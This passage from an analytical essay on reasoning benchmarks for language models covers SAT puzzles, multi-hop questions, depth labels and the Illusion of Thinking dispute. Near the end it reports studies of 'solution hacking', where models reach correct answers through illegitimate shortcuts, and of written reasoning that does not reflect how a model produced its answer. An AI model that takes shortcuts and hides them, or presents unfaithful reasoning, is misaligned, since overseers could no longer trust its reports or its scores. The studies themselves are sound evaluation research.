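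The gap disappeared when the models received ten documents that included all the necessary ones, and in some cases they did better in the invented world. They could therefore combine unfamiliar facts about as well as familiar ones. The gap came from the search tool, which itself used a language model to index the documents and found fewer of the right ones in the invented world. A tester who saw only the scores with search might have blamed the models' reasoning instead.

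This seems to conflict with Detkov and colleagues' results, in which models did better with real names. But their models had to answer immediately and follow up to six hops, while GPT-5-mini could reason first and needed at most four documents. Familiar names may matter mainly when a model has little opportunity to reason through the text.

Gu and colleagues also had the models navigate between pages by clicking links. When the models were given only the links, GPT-5-mini's success rate was 31.0 percentage points higher in the real world, and Gemini's was 20.5 points higher. When they were also given the page text, the gaps were 21.7 and 13.5 points. In 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps in the real world with links only, its written reasoning mentioned something it hadn't yet read on any page. One model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area page reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and that its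 page would probably link there.

Whether using prior knowledge counts as a shortcut depends on what the tester wants to claim. Knowing where Ghent is makes an agent better at using the web. It wouldn't help with a company's internal documents, so the score in the invented world is a better guide to performance there.

### Generic concepts in medical questions

Graphs that link medical concepts can contain another kind of shortcut. General terms such as "inflammation" and "blood" connect to almost everything, so a solver could use one to get from a symptom to a disease without knowing the specific mechanism. Zi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Shortcut*, tried to prevent this in ShatterMed-QA, a set of 10,558 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. Before building their graph, they removed every term that occurred more than 50 times in their medical texts, along with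 a list of generic terms.

A language model then wrote a patient story around each two-hop chain without naming the middle concept. In one chain, diabetes causes certain sugar-damaged molecules to build up, which leads to weaker bone-building cells. One of the wrong options comes from a sibling of the middle concept, the build-up of sorbitol, which diabetes also causes and which leads to nerve-cell damage. Nerve-cell damage is therefore a real complication of diabetes, but it is the wrong answer for this patient.

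Zi and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini chose the sibling option in 53% of its wrong answers, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three wrong options. They take this as evidence that models rely on shortcuts. But GPT-5-mini made only 66 errors on the 2,019 hard questions, so the 53% is 35 answers. The sibling option is also supposed to be the most plausible wrong answer, and a model that reasoned properly but lacked one fact would tend to choose it too. Supplying the source paragraph among other documents corrected two thirds of the errors, which suggests that many of them came from missing knowledge.

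The pruning had little effect on how directly concepts were connected. In the Chinese graph, the average shortest path between concepts grew from 3.549 to 3.603 steps.

Three physicians reviewed the 327 hard Chinese questions and flagged 63, of which they considered 21 incorrect, 33 ambiguous and 9 out of step with current guidelines. GPT-5-mini gave the stored answer to 315 of the 327, so it must have matched the stored answer on at least 9 of the 21 questions that the physicians considered incorrect. A high score on those questions can't be evidence of sound diagnosis. The model may have learned the same textbook associations that went into the questions.

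### Questions written backward for web search

BrowseComp (2025) uses the open web instead of a fixed set of passages. Each question starts from a short fact and is written so that the answer is hard to find by searching but easy to check once found. *AgentFugue* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test AI agents, describes the questions as designed so that no single search finds the answer. According to *DLLM Agent* (2026), many questions in the Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, also start from known answers.

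For example, an author could pick an obscure novel and ask for a book from the 1970s whose writer trained as a vet and whose translator later became a government minister. Many books meet each condition, but few meet all three. This question has several parts but no fixed chain, because a solver can start with any condition. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark of the same type, separates the two structures. In 160 of its 300 verified questions, the solver needs one finding to search for the next. The other 140 list independent conditions that together identify the answer.

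Adding conditions to such a question can make each one less necessary, even though the question looks more demanding. Suppose there are a million books, and each condition independently holds for one in a hundred. Three conditions leave an average of one book besides the intended one, and four leave 0.01. If the question lists five, it is over-determined, in the sense used in the logic audits, because a solver can ignore any one condition and almost certainly still find the right book.

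Even a question with a real chain doesn't force the agent to follow it. *DLLM Agent* describes a question that depends on first finding a scientist's birth year. An agent could instead think of a likely answer from memory, much as the models used what they knew about Ghent, and use the web to check it against the clues. This approach is more attractive when answers are easy to check. An agent could also find a page that leaks the answer.

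As with the CLUTRR stories, a question may have a second correct answer. *K-BrowseComp* requires a unique answer, and when a model in the paper's own tests gives a definite answer that differs from the stored one, a person checks whether it is a plausible alternative. This check catches only the alternatives that some model found.

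## Whether difficulty settings predict errors and carry over

People tend to expect a model to fail more often as a problem's depth or number of hops rises. Juran and colleagues tested this on 600 problems from ProofPlant, their generator of problems in which every planned step is mandatory. A model had to say whether a statement follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither. The table gives the share of correct answers for statements that follow from the premises or contradict them.

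| Mandatory steps | gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | gpt-oss-120b, high effort | Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–7 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8–12 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 13–20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The forecast holds for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and more reasoning effort barely helps it. Its accuracy falls faster as steps increase than it would if each step had the same independent chance of error. Under that assumption, accuracy of 0.89 at two steps would imply about 0.7 at five or six steps and 0.4 at sixteen. Accuracy also fell among problems with fewer than 15 premises, from 0.58 with up to seven steps to 0.17 with 13 or more, so longer texts don't explain the decline.

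A score of 0.10 is well below the one in three expected from random guessing because gpt-oss-120b answers "neither" when it fails to find a proof. Its responses cite a missing premise, but in every error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the premise was in the text. On problems where "neither" is correct, the models scored 97–99%. Therefore, gpt-oss-120b would score about 54% at the greatest depths on a test with equal numbers of the two kinds of problem, even though it gives the same answer nearly every time.

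DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors, so the problems are solvable as written, and the low scores reflect one model's limits. Gemma made about ten errors, mostly on the deepest problems. Both models date from 2026, and for models at this level, 20 mandatory steps are too few to show where depth starts to matter.

### Difficulty that the depth label leaves out

Stated depth is a weaker guide to errors in FLD×2, the generated deduction problems in which a stated depth of 5 requires only about two particular steps. Juran and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 763 of these problems. Errors grew with stated depth, but longer proofs also use general statements more often, and these cause errors too. gpt-oss-120b got 77% of the problems right when the standard proof used no general statement and 44% when it used one. DeepSeek got 96% and 77% right, excluding replies without a clear answer.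 In statistical models that included both factors, each predicted errors beyond what the other explained.

The English wording probably contributes to the gap in accuracy between problems with and without general statements, but it explains only a small part of it. FLD×2 often expresses a general rule with "something", as in "Something that is blue is kind", and the models interpret this in their replies as a claim about one particular thing. Juran and colleagues replaced only that word with "everything" in 161 problems and asked each model three times per version. Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek. The uncertainty range for the gain was 0 to 13 points for gpt-oss-120b and −1 to 11 for DeepSeek, so neither gain is clearly above zero. Results on the unchanged wording also varied by about as much from one day to another.

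For gpt-oss-120b, problems whose premises combine in several orders were harder than those in which every step is mandatory, after allowing for length and general statements. This was unexpected, because a solver needs to find only one of the several proofs. Juran and colleagues detected no such effect for DeepSeek. A low certified depth therefore does not guarantee that a problem is easy, either in theory or for a model.

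### The hard region of random 3-SAT

The number of clauses per variable is a difficulty setting for random 3-SAT, and its effect on solver programs is well understood. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. A formula with ten variables has 1,024 assignments, so on average about 71 of them satisfy a formula with 20 clauses, about three satisfy one with 43 clauses, and 0.02 satisfy one with 80. In large formulas, the change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable, called the phase transition, is abrupt and happens at about 4.27 clauses per variable.

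Solver programs need the most computation near that point. With few clauses, almost any choice of values leads to a solution, and with many, a wrong choice soon produces a contradiction. In between, a program has to follow many choices a long way before it can rule them out.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They used formulas with at most ten variables and turned each clause into a dinner guest who likes some dishes and dislikes others. The model had to choose a menu that satisfied everyone or report that none existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on both sides of the transition, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did better in the hard region than the other four in the easy ones.

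Hazra and colleagues see the drop as a sign that most models struggle once statistical shortcuts are unavailable. Guessing could explain some of the drop. The weaker models' accuracy rose with the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, as it would for a solver that mostly guesses. With ten variables and 20 clauses, about one random guess in 14 succeeds, compared with about one in 300 with 43 clauses. R1's accuracy didn't depend on the share of satisfying assignments, which is better evidence of systematic search than its higher score.

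Results differed for larger formulas. In their 2026 study of SAT solving, Zhang and colleagues tested models on 320 formulas of 75 variables at each of five clause ratios. The models that nearly always answered "satisfiable" scored close to zero from 5.0 clauses per variable upward, and their scores did not recover at the higher ratios where formulas become easy again for solver programs. The clause ratio predicts these models' errors very well, but only because it predicts whether a formula is satisfiable.

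### Pairs that differ by one edit

A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores 95% on a test with 95 satisfiable formulas and 5 unsatisfiable ones. With equal numbers of each, it scores 50%, the same as a model that guesses at random would be expected to score. Zhang and colleagues therefore built matched pairs by taking an unsatisfiable formula and making it satisfiable with one small edit. They added or removed a "not", swapped in another variable, or deleted a clause. A model gets credit only if it judges both formulas correctly.

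| How the solver answers | Accuracy, 95 to 5 mix | Accuracy, equal mix | Both in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Right on all satisfiable and 60% of unsatisfiable formulas | 98% | 80% | 60% |

With 25 or more variables, models without extended reasoning usually got fewer than 20% of the pairs right, while their ordinary accuracy stayed around 50%. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50, but only about a fifth of its 50-variable runs finished in time, so the 35% figure is unreliable. These results don't show where current models would start to fail.

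The pair score is also lower simply because a model has to be right twice. A model that is right 77% of the time on each formula, independently, would get both right 59% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on graph colouring, GPT-5's ordinary accuracy was 77% and its pair score was 60%. They take the gap as a sign that ordinary scores overstate reasoning, but a pair score reveals a bias only when it is well below what independent answers would give, as it is for the models that always answer "satisfiable".

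Asking for the solution itself is another way to catch this bias. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) does this with 2-SAT, in which each clause has two literals and a program can always find the answer quickly. The paper uses separate generators for different structures, including one that plants a backbone, a set of variables that have the same values in every solution. The table shows results for formulas with 50 clauses. The first number is the percentage of correct verdicts, and the second is the percentage of satisfiable formulas for which the model gave a valid assignment.

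| Structure of the formula | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable, with a cycle of implications | 12 | 82 | 57 |
| Most variables copy or negate a few others | 93 / 0 | 98 / 8 | 100 / 8 |
| Planted backbone | 98 / 72 | 100 / 77 | 100 / 98 |
| Two simple groups joined by one clause | 98 / 13 | 100 / 62 | 100 / 83 |

Llama answered "satisfiable" for 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas overall, so most of its correct verdicts on the satisfiable ones reflect a tendency to give that answer. Every row has the same number of clauses, yet GPT-OSS-120B found a satisfying assignment as rarely as 8% of the time in one row and as often as 98% in another. Each cell covers only ten formulas in six wordings, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. Setting difficulty by clause count alone would therefore mix very easy problems with nearly impossible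 ones. The planted backbone is among the easy structures for all three models, so a benchmark made only of such formulas would overstate how well they solve 2-SAT.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In these SAT tests, a solver program had confirmed the correct answer to every formula. The best-known dispute about a difficulty scale concerns a study in which some settings had no solution. In that study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave models four puzzles that can grow to any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.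 The fourth puzzle, Blocks World, is a version of Blocksworld.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all early reasoning models, solved the small puzzles but none beyond a certain size. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning up to a point, then less, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

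The clearest fault was in River Crossing. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most one less than twice the boat's capacity. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for puzzles with four or more pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible. The grading program still recorded a failure for each one. Planting a solution in each puzzle would have prevented this mistake. Shojaee and colleagues later limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs.

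Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out the impossible puzzles and also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on output length. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2^*n* − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates ten tokens (units of text) per move. At that rate, twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen take about 82,000. The models had at most 64,000, so they could not list every move for more than twelve disks.

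But most models failed before nine disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's first version put the limit at around seven disks because it assumed that a model repeats all earlier moves at every step, which he corrected after readers objected. He now argues that models stop early by choice, and cites a reply in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop to avoid being too long. That explains some failures, but one reply isn't enough to tell how many. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* mentions that Lawsen first published the comment as a joke, and calls some of its objections legitimate.

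Checker Jumping supports the Apple researchers. With *n* checkers of each colour, the shortest solution has (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, so ten of each colour take 120 moves, or about 1,200 tokens at Lawsen's rate. Every size has a solution, and output limits are not a factor. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested the Tower of Hanoi again and found that token limits were not the main constraint. Its budget of 30,000 tokens was enough to list the moves for eleven disks at Lawsen's rate.

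Long answers are still an odd way to measure reasoning, because a small change in per-token accuracy can greatly change the success rate even if the model knows how to solve the puzzle. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time, independently, it completes a 10,000-token answer without an error less than 0.005% of the time. At 99.99%, it succeeds about 37% of the time. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi instead of listing its 32,767 moves. Their accuracy was very high, although he ran only a few trials. However, the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled the program. Shojaee and colleagues' results are reasonable evidence that the models of early 2025 could not carry out a long procedure reliably, but weaker evidence that they could not find one.

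The number of moves is also a poor way to compare difficulty across the four puzzles. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. Blocks World has far shorter solutions, but finding the shortest is computationally hard. The models were instructed to find the shortest solution, even though the grading program accepted any valid one.

Other tasks without these faults show a similar decline. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* asked models to count how often certain words occur in a paragraph, which gets longer without getting harder to understand. With five attempts at each problem, OpenAI's o1 succeeded on 95% of those with six words to count and paragraphs of at least 150 words. Its success rate fell below 40% with three or more words to count and paragraphs of at least 2,000 words.

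*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) uses mazes with locked doors. Its generator works backward from the goal, placing each key and door so that a route always exists. The chance of success fell roughly as exp(−*L*/*L*₀), where *L* is the number of actions on the planted route and *L*₀ depends on the model. The best model in the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an *L*₀ of 85.7, which corresponds to getting each action right 98.8% of the time. For the small Llama-3.2-3B, *L*₀ was 1.6. GPT-5's success rate declined in the same way. A model had to reproduce the planted route exactly, so a valid detour counted as a failure.

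Irrelevant facts about the maze also affected success. With routes of 40 to 60 actions, adding them lowered Gemini's success rate from over 70% to about 20%. On the fitted curve, a route would have to be more than 100 actions longer to have the same effect. Two mazes with the same planted depth can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and a reported limit on how many steps a model can handle applies only at the level of distraction tested.

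### New words and new encodings

A difficulty setting that measured something general would predict performance however the problem was worded. Mystery Blocksworld tests this directly by keeping the rules of Blocksworld but replacing the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two versions match in plan length, mandatory actions and number of solutions. They cite earlier results in which models from before o1 solved up to 62.6% of the ordinary problems but less than 5% of the renamed ones. Since the structure is identical, the drop comes from the wording alone. Those models are at least two years old, so the results are weak evidence about today's models, but they show that plan length doesn't predict how a model will do when the names change.

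More recent models are also sensitive to wording, though less so. Es-sebbani and colleagues put their 2-SAT formulas into six fixed sentence patterns, with themes such as door locks and team membership, and accuracy differed little among them. When a language model turned each clause into a short paragraph of a detective, spy or heist story, accuracy fell by about 25 points. An automatic check recovered the original clause from nearly all the paragraphs, so little information was lost. The model being tested had to extract the logic from the story first, and the number of clauses doesn't measure the difficulty of that added step.

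Notation can lower a model's scores even without a story. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented the same formulas in mathematical symbols, in two kinds of story about cookies, and in DIMACS, the input format of solver programs. In DIMACS, the clause "A or not B or C" becomes a line such as "1 -2 3 0". DIMACS is as precise as the symbols and shorter, yet DeepSeek-R1 found 9% fewer solutions with it and QwQ-32B 10% fewer. Both models often reasoned directly with the numbers and confused what the numbers stood for. GPT-4.1 sometimes translated the lines into ordinary notation first, and its scores varied less between formats.

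Zhang and colleagues also converted their formulas into two other problems with the same correct answers. One was vertex cover, which asks whether a limited number of points can touch every line in a network. The other was a three-dimensional packing problem. Across all models, a model's answer to a formula matched its answer to the vertex-cover version in 75.3% of cases and to the packing version in 80.2%. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of stable decision rules across representations.

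However, a model could agree with itself this often without using shared reasoning. If it answered "yes" 85% of the time on each version, independently, its answers would match about 75% of the time. Most of the models had a strong bias of this kind on SAT. GPT-5's results are more informative because it could solve the originals. With 25 variables, it got both members of a pair right 79% of the time for SAT but only about 27% for vertex cover.

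The conversion itself may explain much of this drop. In the textbook method, each variable becomes two points and each clause three, so a formula with 25 variables and about 90 clauses turns into a network of more than 300 points. The model then has much more to keep track of, even though the number of variables hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest using SAT performance as an upper bound for other constraint tasks. That makes sense for a system that translates those tasks into SAT, but not necessarily for a model that can use a problem's own structure. When answers to the packing problem and SAT differed, the packing answer was right nearly as often as the SAT answer (47% against 53%).

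### Whether model rankings carry over

A benchmark might still rank models correctly even if its scores have no fixed meaning outside that benchmark. SATQuest has 140 pairs of formulas with 3 to 16 variables. Models have to decide whether the formulas can be satisfied, solve them, and do harder tasks such as finding a smallest group of clauses that contradict each other. OpenAI's o3-mini led with 56%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 42%, QwQ-32B with 40%, GPT-4.1 with 38% and DeepSeek-V3 with 36%. Some small models scored below 10%.

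Zhao and colleagues describe this order as broadly consistent with two other benchmarks, GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (the generated grid puzzles), but they give no correlation. When the models range from small, weak ones to leading reasoning models, almost any demanding test will produce a similar order. The evidence for the order of closely ranked models is weak. Each model answered 2,800 questions, so a two-point gap could be due to chance, even before accounting for the many questions that share a formula.

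The ranking of models can even change between generators for the same kind of problem. In Es-sebbani and colleagues' 2-SAT tests with 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B found valid assignments more often than Qwen3-Next-80B on formulas with a planted backbone (98% against 77%). On unsatisfiable cycles, Qwen3-Next led 82% to 57%. A ranking from one generator is therefore weak evidence about which of two similar models is better at logic, let alone at science or planning.

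### What training on a setting teaches

Training offers another test of whether a difficulty setting captures something general, because a model that learns a skill from generated problems should be able to use it on others. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to find satisfying assignments for formulas with three to eight variables, written in mathematical notation. The model also improved on larger formulas, but it hardly improved when the same task was presented as a story or in DIMACS format. Training on a harder task, satisfying as many clauses as possible in an unsatisfiable formula, also helped the model find satisfying assignments, but training on satisfying assignments did not help with the harder task.

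Juran and colleagues tested whether problems with more mandatory steps make better training material. They built two sets of problems with the same average planted depth of 5.8. An average of 2.5 steps were mandatory in the first set, and all or nearly all were in the second. The second set initially seemed better, mostly because of the link between "not" and the label. Once that link was balanced, a small Qwen3 model did equally well on eight tests after training on either set. This suggests that overstating depth did little harm to training at this scale.

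Training only on deep problems worked poorly. A model trained only on problems with eight or more mandatory steps answered "neither" for about half of the FLD×2 problems that have a proof or disproof, and scored 0.32. A model trained only on problems with one to three steps scored 0.62. When the first model gave an answer other than "neither", it was right about as often as the second. It had mostly learned to answer "neither" too often, much as gpt-oss-120b does on deep problems.

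The best results came from mixing depths and problem types, including modal logic, which deals with what is possible or necessary. Juran and colleagues compared such mixtures with ordinary planted proofs on Qwen3 models of up to eight billion parameters. For the largest model, an even mixture raised accuracy from 69% to 75% on the modal reasoning test ModalBench and from 77% to 79% on ProverQA. Replacing the certified proofs in a mixture with ordinary ones made no significant difference, so the benefit came from variety.

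On ProofWriter, the same mixture scored 78%, against 87% for ordinary planted proofs. But "not" appears in 96% of the ProofWriter statements that contradict the premises and in only 7% of those that follow from them, so a rule that looks only for "not" scores 94.5%. On the 22 problems where this rule gives the wrong answer, models trained on a certified mixture tuned for development scores did better at three of the four sizes. So few problems provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that the higher ProofWriter score partly reflects a generator artifact.

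Certified depth did make a difference when Juran and colleagues had models write proofs. They counted an answer as supported if it was correct and followed from the premises it cited. On new problems with 11 to 15 mandatory steps, a model trained on certified problems gave supported answers 67% of the time, compared with 12% for one trained on ordinary planted problems. On propositional logic, which neither model had trained on, both gave supported answers only 5% of the time.

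Juran and colleagues also tested the trained models on groups of three related problems: one in which the statement follows from the premises, a copy with a necessary premise removed, and a copy with the statement negated. Whatever the training mixture, the models kept answering that the statement follows even when the necessary premise was missing. No model solved all three problems in more than about a third of the groups.

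## Inspecting how models reach the answer

A planted depth or number of hops describes one route to the answer, but a model may take another. Testers can read the model's written solution to find out which route it took.

### One answer by three routes

Suppose an author picks 17 and 23 and writes this problem to test algebra: "Two positive whole numbers have a sum of 40 and a product of 391. What is the larger number?"

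The first solver squares the sum and subtracts four times the product, which gives the square of the difference between the numbers. Here that is 1,600 − 1,564 = 36, so the numbers differ by 6 and must be 17 and 23. The second solver goes through all 20 pairs that add up to 40, from 1 and 39 to 20 and 20, and finds that only 17 and 23 have the right product. The third solver guesses 17 and 23 because they add up to 40 and their product must end in 1, as 391 does. But 13 and 27 also meet both conditions, and their product is 351.

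All three solvers answered 23 and got full marks, though the third proved nothing. The second avoided the algebra but proved the answer by trying every possible pair.

### Checking written steps with a program

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a set of planted problems that let a program check each step a model writes. In one example, Fae is a cat, every cat is a carnivore, and no carnivore is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous. The sentences are simple enough that a program can translate the model's steps into logic and test whether each one follows.

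The strictest measure accepts only steps of the planted kind. More lenient measures also let a model skip a step or merge two rules, as in "every cat is not herbivorous". Across 48 experiments with GPT-3 models, accuracy on the true-or-false question correlated well with the most lenient measure and poorly with the strictest. Saparov and He conclude that strict matching may underrate models and that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning. The second conclusion holds only for averages, because a correlation across experiments doesn't show that any particular right answer came with a sound proof.

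The written steps also showed why proofs failed. On five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of the best model's steps were valid under the planted rules. Its failed proofs usually first went wrong at a step that was valid but useless for the proof, such as "Fae is a mammal". A true-or-false score wouldn't have shown that the model could make valid deductions but often chose unhelpful ones.

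In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to generated arithmetic stories. They trained small models only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid solution. This rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. The program couldn't parse almost half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations, and most of the others used the wrong quantity in some step.

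The check uses a strict definition of "wrong". In one story, each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. A solution that used the number of manatees per marsh in place of the number of glands per manatee would fail the check, even though the two numbers are equal.

### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

In *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned 2,100 SAT formulas into stories and asked models whether all the conditions could hold together. Models had to give an assignment if they answered yes and explain the conflict if they answered no. When the verdict was right, GPT-4o judged the explanation. The percentages in the table are out of all puzzles of each kind.

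| Model | Satisfiable: right verdict | Right verdict and accepted assignment | Unsatisfiable: right verdict | Right verdict and accepted explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0 | 46.1 | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| o4-mini | 95.0 | 73.2 | 83.6 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5 | 70.3 | 90.3 | 82.1 |

Claude produced an accepted assignment for only 56% of the satisfiable puzzles it judged correctly. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to a habit of answering "satisfiable" without finding an assignment, which fits the bias seen in other SAT tests.

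The judging probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of puzzle. An assignment had to satisfy every clause, but an explanation of a conflict only had to meaningfully reflect the stored reason. In a human check of 100 examples, GPT-4o's judgments were 93% accurate, and it mostly erred by rejecting sound solutions after extracting only part of the assignment. Testers could avoid some of these errors by asking for the assignment in a fixed format and checking it with a program.

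### Shortcuts on hard science problems

Most science problems have no underlying formula that a program could check, so someone has to read the solution. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They use the term "solution hacking" for reaching a correct answer by replacing an essential step with a shortcut. The shortcut bypasses the ability the problem is meant to test, and nothing else in the solution establishes the answer. Examples include numerical search, incomplete enumeration, extending a pattern from a few cases, and working back from a remembered answer.

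The same technique, such as testing candidate answers, can be legitimate in one solution and a shortcut in another. One model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed the percentage, but never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). Testing candidates would have been legitimate if the model had used the percentage to rule these out.

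Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions and marked 35.2% as hacks. Ren and colleagues had deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so this is not an estimate of how common hacks are. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the labels can't show how often two experts would agree.

Ren and colleagues used a panel of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) to check the full set of 3,528 solutions for hacks. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions, compared with 64.8% if every solution had been called clean. In chemistry, the panel agreed with the experts on 64.9%, slightly worse than the 67.0% from calling everything clean. Overall, it missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

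Judges sometimes miss a hack because they don't redo the work. One solution included the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. An early version of the automatic judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The last two figures include weaker models, and are 16.1% and 26.3% for the strongest version in each model family. All these rates include solutions with wrong answers, but the effect on scores depends on the share of correct answers that the panel flagged.

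| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Accuracy without flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Excluding flagged answers moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third among these models, but with about 320 solutions per model, gaps of a few points could be due to chance. The comparison also favours Gemini, because it is on the judging panel and panel members don't judge their own solutions. A flag requires two judges, so both of the other judges must flag a Gemini solution, while any two of the three can flag one of Kimi-K3's.

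Ren and colleagues then told the three panel models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. Excluding answers the panel flagged as hacks, accuracy fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost score had therefore come from flagged answers, but the models also produced fewer proper solutions. On contest mathematics, one milder version of the instructions raised the share of proper correct solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%, so a model that takes a shortcut may be able to derive the answer when told to.

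### Whether models find more than one proof

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created *LogicGraph*, a planted benchmark of 900 problems in which a model can use any valid route. They built each problem backward from its conclusion, with 2 to 19 known proofs, and asked models to find as many proofs as they could. Two proofs count as different only if they need different premises, so all 42 proofs of the implication chain in Juran and colleagues' audit would count as one.

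A language model translates the written steps into logic, and a theorem prover checks them. This method agreed with human reviewers, who were co-authors of the paper, on 95.2% of proofs. Models that judged the proofs without a prover agreed with the reviewers on at most 83.9%, even when given reference proofs. In one case, a solution drew a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. The prover rejected it, but the model judges accepted it, apparently filling in the missing rule themselves.

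Gemini 3 Pro found at least one valid proof for 96.1% of the problems, but only 59.6% of the available proofs. For OpenAI's o3, the figures were 58.3% and 17.9%. On one problem with four proofs, o3 offered several solutions that were all the same proof. Wu and colleagues conclude that models commit early to one route and don't explore alternatives.

The evidence that models explore less when there are more routes is weaker. The share of proofs Gemini found fell from 70.0% on problems with two to four proofs to 48.5% on those with eight or more. But the average number it found rose from at most 2.8 (70.0% of four) to at least 3.9 (48.5% of eight).

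A solver needs only one proof, so missing the others isn't a failure of deduction. Having more possible proofs can even help. The model o3 solved 54.3% of the problems with the fewest proofs and 65.7% of those with the most, although the number of proofs was almost unrelated to their length.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A model can write a valid solution that doesn't show how it found the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes validity (the written steps are sound) from faithfulness (the steps reflect what produced the answer), and argues that validity better supports claims about ability. This seems right for a tester who wants to know whether a model can produce a proof, but to find out whether the model used a shortcut, the tester also needs the steps to be faithful.

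In an extreme case, Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on solutions that belonged to other problems. The models still correctly answered 82% of new problems of the usual lengths, mostly the short ones, while writing solutions about unrelated quantities. The models could not have used the written steps to get those answers.

Large models show milder forms of this. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answer from the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B well before the written reasoning revealed it, mostly on easy questions that need only recall. On hard science questions with several steps, the models seemed to still be working out the answer as they wrote, so written reasoning may be more informative there. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also use clearly illogical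 steps to simplify problems without acknowledging it, even when nobody has tried to mislead them.

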